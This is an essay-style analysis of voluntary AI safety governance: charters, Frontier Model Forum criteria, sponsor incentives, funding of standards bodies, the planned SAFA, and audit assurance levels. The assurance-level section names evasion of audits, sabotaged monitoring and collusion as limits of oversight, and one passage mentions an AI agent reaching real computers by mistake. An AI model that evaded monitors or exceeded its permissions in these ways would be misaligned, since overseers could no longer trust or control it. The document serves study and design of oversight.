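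The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 don't seem to have required even a signature. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles gathered technology leaders in September. About 60 industry representatives attended, according to an AFP report in 24 Chasa's *Крал Чарлз III приветства приемането на 10 принципа*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, organised the confidential discussions that followed, which it describes in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that the companies helped to draft the principles but none has formally signed them. Royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the launch.

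One of the ten principles is that "technical power confers no right to govern". The document also calls for rigorous tests before developers deploy new models, and for international agreement on red lines such as biological weapons and AI that copies itself. On liability, The National quotes it as saying that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

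It is hard to tell whom the principles bind. Khaleej Times counts Nvidia among the companies that developed them, and WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Nvidia representatives attended the launch. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stayed away from the launch, and Freedom Bunker reported after the September meeting that he considers safe deployment each company's own responsibility, not a matter for a coordinated pause. If Nvidia later ignored one of the principles, it could fairly say that it had never signed them.

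In the announcement reproduced in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the organisers describe the principles as values and limits against which people might judge their choices. They don't claim to have built a certification scheme. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, adds that engineers still have to turn the principles into practice, including deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

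### Why careless companies sign too

A careless developer has little reason to stay out of charters like these. Suppose that signing takes staff time worth 1 unit to a company and earns it goodwill worth 3 units. A careful company then gains 2 by signing. A careless company gains 2 minus whatever it expects to lose by breaking the promise, so it will stay out only if that expected loss is greater than 2. If the chance of anybody noticing the breach is one in ten, the loss on discovery has to be more than 20 to keep the company out.

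CREST, the Paris signatories and the Ditchley Foundation have announced no penalties for breaking commitments, so a developer that breaks them risks only embarrassment from journalists and campaigners. That embarrassment would probably be greater for a famous company than for an obscure one. This gives well-known developers somewhat more reason to think before signing, but it doesn't show whether they are careful.

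There is still a case for letting everyone sign, because an open charter can reach companies that would fail a strict test, and those may be the ones whose conduct most needs to improve. It can also be a first draft of something stricter, as Benson hopes in CREST's case. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and to create a public repository for them. Outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies have contributed to it, which will be much better evidence of a company's commitment than its signature.

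### The Frontier Model Forum's criteria

The Frontier Model Forum has written membership conditions that an applicant can fail to meet. Its four founders published the original conditions in July 2023 in a joint announcement, which Google titled *Frontier Model Forum*. Members had to develop and deploy frontier models, demonstrate a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to support the forum's work. The announcement defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition would have admitted hardly anyone, and a company that qualified would have lost its eligibility as soon as a rival overtook it.

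The Frontier Model Forum later adopted a more practical definition for membership. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, based on either performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. An applicant in December 2026 would therefore need a model that outperforms those in wide use since December 2025 or earlier, but it could still qualify if newer models were better. The forum says it made the definition broad on purpose, to include more of the organisations that could contribute.

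The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out the current criteria. To meet the capability criterion, a company must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The resources requirement makes this partly a test of size, so a start-up with a small medical model would fail it however safe the model was.

To pass the test of its safety record, the company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it has processes for assessing safety throughout a model's life, and that these may lead it to delay or suspend deployment. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

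These conditions are much better than requiring only a signature, because an applicant must have done something before it applies. A company had to publish safety guidelines of some kind to join the forum, so it is less surprising that members scored higher on the White House commitments and that all six published frameworks.

But the forum judges a company's "track record" mostly by its procedures. Its criteria don't cover how often the company's safeguards have failed, whether its models have harmed anyone, or whether it kept its earlier promises. OpenAI would probably still pass after the Hugging Face break-in, because it has a published framework, it works with outside evaluators, and the pause that followed the break-in is evidence of a process that can stop work. This approach makes some sense, since expelling every company that had an accident would give members a strong reason to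 hide accidents. Still, it means customers can't treat membership as a sign of a clean record.

Finally, a member must commit to taking part in the forum's workshops and activities and to helping fund its safety work for at least three years. This commitment shows that the applicant is serious about the forum and may discourage companies that only want the logo, but it shows very little about the safety of the applicant's models. It is also easier for an established company to make than for a start-up that may not have three years of funding.

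The forum listed six members in June 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its public description doesn't specify who votes on an application. Chris Meserole, the executive director, leads the forum, and an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees it. The forum also planned an advisory board with people from universities and civil society, but only to inform its work. The existing members therefore probably make the final decision on whether a competitor joins.

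Only two companies joined the four founders in the forum's first two years. This may be because the criteria are strict, few companies were eligible, or few were interested. The forum names its members but not any companies it has turned down, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever refused a developer as careful as its members.

The capability test is reasonable for a discussion club, because companies at the frontier encounter dangerous abilities before anyone else does and may speak more freely about them in a small group with the same problems. That reasoning would not justify using the test for a badge that customers rely on to choose suppliers, because the badge would reflect both size and safety, and customers could not separate the two.

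### When a member has to vouch

The forum's criteria don't include a recommendation from an existing member, and CREST, the Paris signatories and the Ditchley Foundation don't ask for one either. A smaller scheme for AI developers may ask for one, but no prominent scheme seems to. The effects of vouching in AI therefore have to be judged from theory and by comparison with other markets.

In theory, vouching is attractive because members know things that a written test would miss. They hire one another's engineers, hear about rushed releases and can tell a serious testing team from a decorative one. Whether they use this knowledge well depends on what they stand to gain. A simple rule describes the choice. A member vouches for an applicant if

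b − qdL − c > 0

Here b is the sponsoring member's gain from a new ally, for instance because one more company has to follow the same rules. The chance that the applicant is careless is q, the chance that somebody detects the carelessness is d, and L is what the sponsor then loses, such as its reputation or its place in the scheme. So qdL is the sponsor's expected loss from the risk that the applicant is careless. The last term, c, is the business the sponsor expects to lose to the applicant once it has the badge.

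Suppose b is 2, d is 0.5 and L is 10, and the applicant doesn't compete with the sponsor, so c is 0. If the applicant has a 20% chance of being careless, the sponsor's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1. The sponsor still gains 1 overall, so it vouches. If the chance is 80%, the expected loss is 4, which exceeds b, so the sponsor refuses. The table shows how the result changes with the sponsor's incentives.

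| Applicant and sponsor | b | q | d | L | c | b − qdL − c | Does the sponsor vouch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful applicant, no rivalry | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Careless applicant, no rivalry | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Careful applicant that competes with the sponsor | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | −0.5 | No |
| Less careful applicant, no rivalry | 2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
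| Careless applicant, sponsor risks nothing | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Careless applicant, sponsor gains a lot | 6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

When the sponsor has no stake in the outcome (L = 0) and no fear of competition (c = 0), it vouches for everyone, so its letter is no better evidence than a signature. When it fears competition, it turns away a careful applicant. Most worrying, in the third and fourth rows, the sponsor rejects a rival with a 20% chance of being careless and accepts a non-rival with a 35% chance. Such a scheme would look selective because it refuses some applicants, even though it admits the riskier of the two companies.

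By this rule, the highest chance of carelessness that a sponsor will tolerate is (b − c)/(dL). With the numbers above, a sponsor accepts a non-rival if the chance is below 40%, but a rival only if it is below 10%. Once c is as large as b, the sponsor won't accept a rival, however careful the rival is.

Changing the penalty would not correct this, because no single penalty sets the same standard for rivals and non-rivals. If the operator cuts L from 10 to 2, the limit for a rival rises to 50%, which is workable, but the limit for a non-rival rises to 200%, so every non-rival gets in. Raising the penalty has the opposite problem. At an L of 20, the expected loss from the careful applicant in the first row is exactly 2, so the sponsor gains nothing by vouching for it and declines.

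Better detection makes sponsors more careful about whom they recommend, but it enters the rule in the same place as the penalty and doesn't change c. The only way to remove the bias against competitors is to let someone who doesn't compete with the applicant do the vouching.

This would matter a lot in frontier AI, where the members of any charter would mostly sell similar products to the same customers. An applicant to the Lakeside Charter would ask for its letters from the two members least worried about competing with it. If all the members are direct rivals, each may decide on its own to refuse, leaving the applicant with no sponsor. An agreement among the members to refuse would be a matter for competition law. A promising applicant may even have more trouble than a mediocre one, because better products take more business from the sponsor.

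An applicant can also find a sponsor that profits when the applicant grows, such as a cloud computing company that rents it machines or an investor that owns part of it. For such a sponsor, b is large, and the last row of the table shows that it may vouch for a company it knows to be careless.

The rule does not account for members trading favours by vouching for each other's partners. A sponsor may also misjudge q, especially when the applicant is new. And L includes only the sponsor's own loss. If a careless developer causes an accident, most of the harm may fall on people who had no say in its admission, so even a sponsor that applies the rule correctly will accept more risk than the public would want.

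### Paid sponsors on London's AIM market

AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller and growing companies, has used a form of vouching since 1995. Each company that wants to list must hire a nominated adviser, or "nomad", approved by the exchange. The adviser must satisfy itself that the company is suitable and confirm this to the exchange. The company must keep an adviser for as long as it is listed. If it is left without one, the exchange suspends trading in its shares and removes it from the market if no replacement takes over within a month.

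The adviser's incentives differ from those of a Lakeside member. The company pays the adviser fees, so b is partly a payment from the applicant. The adviser doesn't compete with the company, so c is close to zero. L consists of the adviser's reputation with investors and any punishment from the exchange. AIM is therefore a fair test of whether reputation can keep a paid sponsor honest, but not of what happens when sponsors have to vouch for their own competitors.

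Espenlaub, Khurshed and Mohamed (2012), in *IPO Survival in a Reputational Market*, studied how long companies lasted on AIM after going public. Those with reputable advisers survived about two years longer than the rest. The advisers may have picked stronger companies or helped them stay strong after listing, but in either case an investor can use the adviser's name as a clue to how long a company will last.

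If a company's survival depended on its adviser's reputation, the exchange's approval of advisers did not make their recommendations equally good. Every company in the study had an adviser, so the useful information was which adviser it had. A charter that announced only that an applicant had "two letters from members" would leave out most of that information. It would do better to publish who wrote the letters and how those members' earlier recommendations turned out.

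The comparison with other exchanges is less favourable to AIM. Gerakos, Lang and Maffett (2013), in *Post-Listing Performance and Private Sector Regulation*, found that AIM companies failed more often and earned lower returns for investors than companies on exchanges with traditional regulation. But Espenlaub and colleagues considered survival on AIM broadly comparable to that of newly listed companies in North America. Both results depend on which companies are compared with AIM's. Companies also choose where to list, and AIM's lighter entry conditions may attract young, risky firms that would fail more often on any exchange.

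A high failure rate can be acceptable in a market built for young companies, since investors can hold shares in many of them and accept that some will become worthless. Customers of a frontier developer can't spread the risk of a serious accident this way. Survival is also only a rough measure of care, because a reckless company can last for years by luck and a careful one can run out of money.

The most useful idea an AI charter could take from AIM is probably the sponsor that doesn't compete with the applicant. A specialist testing firm could vouch for a start-up without fear of losing customers to it, so it would have no competitive reason to refuse a good applicant. But the firm would need income, and if the start-up paid, the firm would have a reason to accept bad applicants.

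## Who pays for the standard and who writes it

A standards body that depends on its members' money has a reason to be lenient, as does an AIM adviser that depends on its clients' fees. The body has to pay for staff, meetings and sometimes expensive tests. The companies most willing to fund these are often the ones that will have to meet the standard, so what they get in return matters a lot.

### From a logo to a board seat

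The cheapest sponsorships buy visibility, such as a logo on the website, which helps the sponsor's marketing but gives it no influence over the standard. A place in a working group is worth more, because the company's engineers can suggest wording while the draft is still open. A vote lets the company help decide which wording is adopted. A board seat usually gives it a say over the budget, the staff and which projects go ahead.

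Four developers pay for their seats on Lakeside's committee for the Gold requirements. If the committee has seven seats, those four hold a majority and can pass any rule they agree on. They could require a $3 million audit, which all four can afford but most start-ups can't.

The Agentic AI Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. It governs shared technology for AI agents, such as MCP, a protocol that lets AI systems use outside tools. Its standards are more about making products work together than about safety, but its price list is unusually clear about what each payment buys.

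Platinum membership of the Agentic AI Foundation costs $350,000 and includes a guaranteed seat on the governing board. The foundation limits this level to eight companies and has no places left. Gold costs $200,000 and lets a company nominate someone for election to a board seat that Gold members share. Silver costs between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on the number of employees, and its members can join and chair working groups. Approved universities, non-profits and government bodies can become Associates for free, but they get no vote and no place on the board. Companies that don't already belong to the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 more. Another version of the benefits list, on the foundation's *Members* page, also included influence over the budget and full voting rights on key decisions for Platinum members.

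This scale makes it fairly cheap for a small company to take part, but not to govern. A start-up with 50 employees that is new to the Linux Foundation pays $10,000 for Silver, or $200 per employee. A company with 10,000 employees pays $95,000, or $9.50 per employee. The Gold price doesn't vary with size, so at $220,000 it costs the start-up $4,400 per employee and the large company $22. No newcomer can buy a guaranteed board seat until one of the eight Platinum members leaves.

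The Agentic AI Foundation had 190 members by May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* (2026) lists TRON, a blockchain company, and Consumer Reports, which tests products for consumers, among the newest members. TRON joined at the Gold tier and can compete for a board seat, while Consumer Reports joined as an Associate and can't vote.

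Influence over technical work doesn't have to depend so closely on funding. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (OpenSSF, 2023), which governs another Linux Foundation body, lets anyone take part in technical projects, including non-members, while a governing board guides the organisation. But a board can still shape technical decisions indirectly, by choosing what to fund or whom to appoint. The board of the Agentic AI Foundation, for instance, appointed the foundation's Technical Committee.

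The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, sells something that looks more like a safety badge. Its *Become an AI Safety Ambassador* offers companies the title of "Premier AI Safety Ambassador", which comes with a digital badge, a logo in the group's AI research publications, speaking slots at some events and a seat on a leadership council. Companies at the second level also get a council seat, but less publicity. The group doesn't advertise prices, which depend on the level and any custom extras. Individuals can download a "supporter" badge for free after filling in a form.

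A hospital could easily mistake the title for a judgement about the developer's models. The advertised terms include no model testing or review of a company's safety record. The confusion is more likely because the Cloud Security Alliance also runs real certifications.

AI Forum New Zealand bases its fees on revenue. A New Zealand-owned start-up less than three years old pays NZ$200 a year if its revenue is below NZ$1 million, and a company with revenue above NZ$75 million pays NZ$17,500. This is much easier on newcomers than a flat fee, but the fees aren't strictly proportional to revenue. A company with revenue of NZ$10 million pays 0.03% of it, and one with NZ$1 billion pays less than 0.002%. Only revenue earned in New Zealand counts, so a huge foreign developer with few local customers could join quite cheaply. The forum offers logos, events and working groups. Its price list doesn't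 give larger payers more votes, though large members can discuss customised benefits.

| | Agentic AI Foundation | Cloud Security Alliance | AI Forum New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the price | Level, plus headcount at Silver | Level and custom extras | Revenue in New Zealand |
| Advertised price | Free to $370,000 | None | NZ$200 to NZ$17,500 |
| Publicity | Logo and press releases | Logo, badge and speaking slots | Logo and articles |
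| Votes or seats | Board seat at Platinum, elected seat at Gold | Seat on a leadership council | None listed |
| Safety conduct required in the advertised terms | None | None | None |

The conditions companies have to meet mostly concern other memberships. The Agentic AI Foundation requires membership of the Linux Foundation, and the Cloud Security Alliance requires its ambassadors to be corporate members first. The Linux Foundation's *The FINOS AI Supplemental Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* requires companies joining that fund to be members of two parent organisations.

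A body that builds shared tools can reasonably accept anyone who will pay and contribute. But payment doesn't help customers tell careful companies from careless ones, because both pay the same fee. The Frontier Model Forum at least combines its funding commitment with a test of safety procedures.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would write safety standards for companies at the frontier. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people quoted in one article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and from other outlets' summaries of that article. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are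 working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

The idea became public on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body led by the United States. He wanted it to resemble FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, rather than be a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already in talks when Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

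FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. The industry pays for it, but most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to it by law, so a firm can't simply leave when it dislikes a decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, which prevents members from quietly agreeing to weaken them.

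SAFA would start without either safeguard. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The most detailed summary of the plan, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House had also told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. A standard that only the three founders support wouldn't meet that condition, since Meta and Nvidia objected.

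The founders want SAFA to support outside organisations that test models before release and to write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. It would define what the companies' existing voluntary commitments require in practice, which could remove much of the vagueness that researchers have found in safety frameworks. It would also set qualifications for external auditors.

The power to help decide who qualifies as an auditor may be the most important. A company with that power can affect the result of its own inspection without changing the auditor's report. For instance, a rule that auditors need five years of experience with frontier models would exclude almost everyone except former employees of the founders and a few organisations that already work with them.

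The choice of advisers raises a similar problem. The working group has considered Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject very well, but METR evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes could be advising on the rules for her own organisation's work, and Christiano has a role at OpenAI, one of the founders. 李 reports that the working group hadn't formally approached some of the people on its lists, so these names may change.

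The working group hasn't agreed whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members believe it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run extra tests. If both bodies tested the same model and got different results, a developer would prefer to advertise the better one. Nobody has said publicly how the two would divide the work.

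The membership rules are also unsettled. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that this would create a new barrier to entry, particularly for open-model developers who did not help write the rules.

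Being left out at first also has advantages, since an exempt developer avoids the cost of assessment while the founders pay it. Exemption becomes a problem if customers start to demand SAFA's approval before the developer can get it, or if the founders settle the standard's details and then lower the threshold to include their rivals.

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator reported in October that it had formally launched, but no announcement from the three founders seems to support this. As of December 2026, SAFA is best treated as a plan. Its founders have not published a charter, a fee scale or a list of members, and Stan notes that they have not set out its enforcement powers.

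### SAFE, a rival proposal with a similar name

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The alliance develops open-source security tools for AI. It began with about two dozen members and had over 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Stack reports that Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral are members, but OpenAI and Anthropic aren't. Google hadn't joined by early August.

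In August, the alliance proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a draft for public comment, though news reports call it a set of guidelines. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, among others, wrote the first version.

Under the proposal, a company that had an AI security incident or near miss would report it confidentially. SAFE would notify anyone affected, study what went wrong, and look for failures that keep happening across companies. It would then publish advice and perhaps reusable tests. The drafters compare this to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme for learning from aviation incidents.

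Some of the proposed advice would have been relevant to the Hugging Face break-in. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists possible recommendations for when an AI system reaches real computers by mistake, including blocking network access by default and automatically stopping an agent whose permissions are unclear. Investigators would also ask whether a cloud or evaluation partner had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on.

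SAFE would not punish anyone, which should encourage companies to report embarrassing near misses that outsiders otherwise rarely hear about. But it also means that customers would learn very little about a developer's safety from its participation, since a company could report incidents without fixing any of them.

The drafters recommend that no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, and that its processes should treat open and proprietary systems equally. Nvidia reduced its own control by handing the whole alliance to the Linux Foundation in September, but the members still share interests. The Linux Foundation made the case for the alliance's work in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*. Anyone can download a model with open weights. Red Hat, one of the drafters, discusses SAFE alongside its support for a Microsoft letter in favour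 of open weights. Companies that profit from open models may be slow to conclude that openness caused an accident, while SAFA's founders, which mostly sell access to closed models, may be quick to blame openness.

### When rival standards bodies help

Suppose Lakeside refuses to certify a developer's model, and the developer takes it to a friendlier body with a similar badge. Economists call this forum shopping. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains how a company chooses among bodies that could endorse its technology, and the reasoning also applies to safety badges.

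In a simplified version, customers value a model at a + b after paying for it. They can already judge a from the product and the developer's reputation. The hidden part, b, might be how thoroughly the developer tested the model, and only a standards body can discover it. The body endorses the model if

a + b + απ ≥ 0

Here π is the profit the developer would make from endorsement, and α is the weight the body gives that profit. If α is zero, the body cares only about customers, so it endorses only models that are worth buying. As α rises, it also endorses worse models.

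Customers know roughly how lenient each body is. They buy an endorsed model if such models are worth having on average, that is, if a plus the average b of endorsed models is at least zero. The developer therefore picks the most lenient body whose endorsement still persuades customers to buy.

Suppose b is evenly spread between −10 and 10, and a is −2, so customers wouldn't buy without an endorsement. A body that cares only about customers would require b to be at least 2, and 40% of models would pass. A lenient body could accept any model with b of at least −6. The average b of its endorsed models would be 2, exactly enough to offset a, so customers would still be willing to buy. It would pass 80% of models, and customers would be better off without half of those.

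| What customers can already judge (a) | Lowest b that a customer-minded body accepts | Share that pass | Lowest b that a lenient body can accept and still be trusted | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 40% | −6 | 80% |
| −6 | 6 | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| −8 | 8 | 10% | 6 | 20% |

The less customers already trust a developer, the stricter the standards body it needs. In Lerner and Tirole's model, companies with less attractive technology also make more concessions to users, such as cheaper licences. For an AI developer, a concession might be giving outside researchers more access. The best-known developers may therefore have the least need for a demanding standard, which is a reason to be careful about letting them write it.

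Adding a lenient rival can make customers worse off even when they aren't fooled. In the first row, customers gain 4 on average from a model that the strict body endorses, and nothing from one that the lenient body endorses. If they can't tell the two badges apart, the lenient body can endorse every model, and customers who trust its badge lose 2 on average. The same thing can happen if a body keeps its refusals secret, because a developer can apply to several bodies and advertise only the one that endorsed its model.

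The model also leaves out that AI customers may be happy with a lenient badge if the product works well for them and an accident would mostly hurt other people. A hospital might care a great deal about errors in patient notes and much less about whether the same AI system could help someone attack a power station. Competition for customers gives a standards body little reason to be strict about the risk of such an attack.

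A rival body is more useful when the dominant one keeps out careful companies. Suppose SAFA's founders refused to assess a start-up because it threatened their business. A second body with equally strict tests could certify the start-up, which would then lose fewer customers because of SAFA's refusal. Even the possibility of a second body might persuade SAFA to keep its fees down and its admissions fair. But a second body helps only if customers can see that its tests are as strict as SAFA's. Otherwise the founders can dismiss its badge as easy to earn, and customers won't know whether to believe them.

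SAFE could not discipline SAFA in this way for now, because SAFE would not certify anyone. The two overlap mainly in incident reporting. If SAFA's guidelines required public disclosure, a developer might prefer SAFE's confidential process and then claim that it had already reported the incident. However, SAFE's proposed members include customers, cloud providers and independent researchers, who could also report it.

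Standards bodies can make forum shopping harder by using the same definitions. In a project called MOSAIC, several groups that work on AI security standards plan to agree on the meaning of terms such as "safety" and "risk", and to share information about their work. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes the project as open to any mature initiative. Shared definitions would make it easier for a hospital to notice that one body's "full safety test" was only the first step in another's testing, though they wouldn't make a weak standard stronger.

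### Should the founders be in charge?

SAFA's founders have the most direct experience with frontier models, and their employees know which tests are easy to cheat. A standard written without their help could require a lot of paperwork and miss the real dangers.

They can also act quickly. The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of SAFE about a week after it was founded, while the federal plan for a standards body stalled. But writing a draft is much easier than getting rivals to follow it, and SAFA had spent months in private discussion without producing a public text.

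The strongest argument for accepting the founders' money is probably that testing frontier models is expensive. It takes a lot of computing power and people whom developers would pay very well. Hassabis wrote that funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry". If CAISI really can't afford to test these models thoroughly, refusing the money could mean worse tests.

The founders can pay for the standard without being given control of it. But if three founders each paid a third of the budget and could leave at any time, any of them could threaten to withdraw its share after a finding it disliked. Staff could weigh that risk before publishing even if no founder made an explicit threat. The founders also compete with the companies that would later come under the standard. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American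 companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Competition law has its own tests for whether such an accusation is fair. Gomez objects to who writes the guardrails for AI and whose interests they protect, not to guardrails themselves.

Another worry is that the new body would be mostly for show. 李 cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting one up.

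The case for founder control is therefore much stronger for drafting technical tests than for setting the threshold, approving auditors or deciding who gets in. The founders could supply engineers and computing power while people with no stake in any developer made the other decisions. To protect the budget, the founders could commit their money for several years, with no refund if they left. Fees could rise with revenue from frontier models so that start-ups could afford to join, and paying more wouldn't bring extra votes. None of this would need a new law, so the founders could put it all in the charter before SAFA opens.

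## How certification tiers work

Whoever writes the standard also has to decide how many levels it has and what a higher level means. In AI safety, a level can describe the model, the developer's precautions or the quality of the inspection, so a Gold rating doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safer than one rated Silver.

### Danger, safeguards and confidence

OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe how dangerous a model is, so a higher level is a warning. Other scales rate how strict a developer's safeguards are. On those scales, a developer near the bottom might only filter obviously dangerous requests, while one near the top might also protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

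Tiers can also indicate how confident outsiders can be in what a developer tells them, based on how much an auditor saw. The Lakeside Charter's tiers range from Bronze, which requires a published report, to Gold, which requires an auditor to watch the tests. No tier requires a minimum score, so a developer whose model did badly on every test could still hold Gold if an auditor watched.

Consider two invented developers:

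| | Harbour | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the model | Low: it summarises patient notes | Critical: it can break into well-defended computer systems |
| Safeguards | Basic filters | Strong filters, guarded weights and monitoring of internal use |
| Confidence from the audit | Three weeks of outside tests | Six months of tests, documents and interviews |

If a scheme combined the three results into one badge, Summit might get Gold and Harbour Bronze, although Summit could easily be the riskier company. It would be clearer to publish the results separately and let the model's danger set the minimum for the other two. OpenAI's framework already bases its minimum safeguards on the model's danger.

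### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed scale of confidence for AI. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with more access and fewer assumptions than the one before. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have both experience of doing audits and an interest in demand for them.

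| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What an outsider could conclude | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, tested from outside with some filters off; a few internal documents; the company's statements | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose |
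| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions; any relevant employee; continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties |
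| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; the hardware itself; buildings, at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions even if it tried to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model under examination is the one customers actually use, but still assumes that the company isn't deliberately deceiving anyone. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 address deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 partly for agreements between the United States and China.

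A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company is safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A developer that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" without the findings therefore tells customers only that the audit was careful.

The paper's other main warning is about "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about one part of a company but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, an auditor might approve a public chatbot while a more powerful internal version runs with fewer restrictions. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an audit of OpenAI's public products could have been accurate and still missed the danger. A company with a well-defended product may also store its model weights insecurely, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the product's filters.

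A correct audit finding can quickly become outdated, because a developer may relax a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. A badge that stays valid for two years regardless of changes to the model would not meet this requirement.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. It roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. As of January 2026, it describes AAL-1 as possible immediately and projects that AAL-2 will be ready by the middle of the year if companies invest in it. It suggests, with much less confidence, that AAL-3 and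 AAL-4 might be possible in 2027.

By these definitions, METR's work inside Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1 but probably falls short of AAL-3, because METR has no access to the models' architecture. OpenAI's programme is harder to classify, because AAL-2 includes interviews with staff in several departments, but OpenAI restricts its evaluators' contact with employees.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves out

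Developers can already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI standard, but the certificate has no levels, so a company either passes or fails. It covers a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines the company uses to handle AI. According to *ISO 42001 explained* by DQS, one of the accredited bodies that issue the certificate, the standard deals with governance, risk management and continual improvement.

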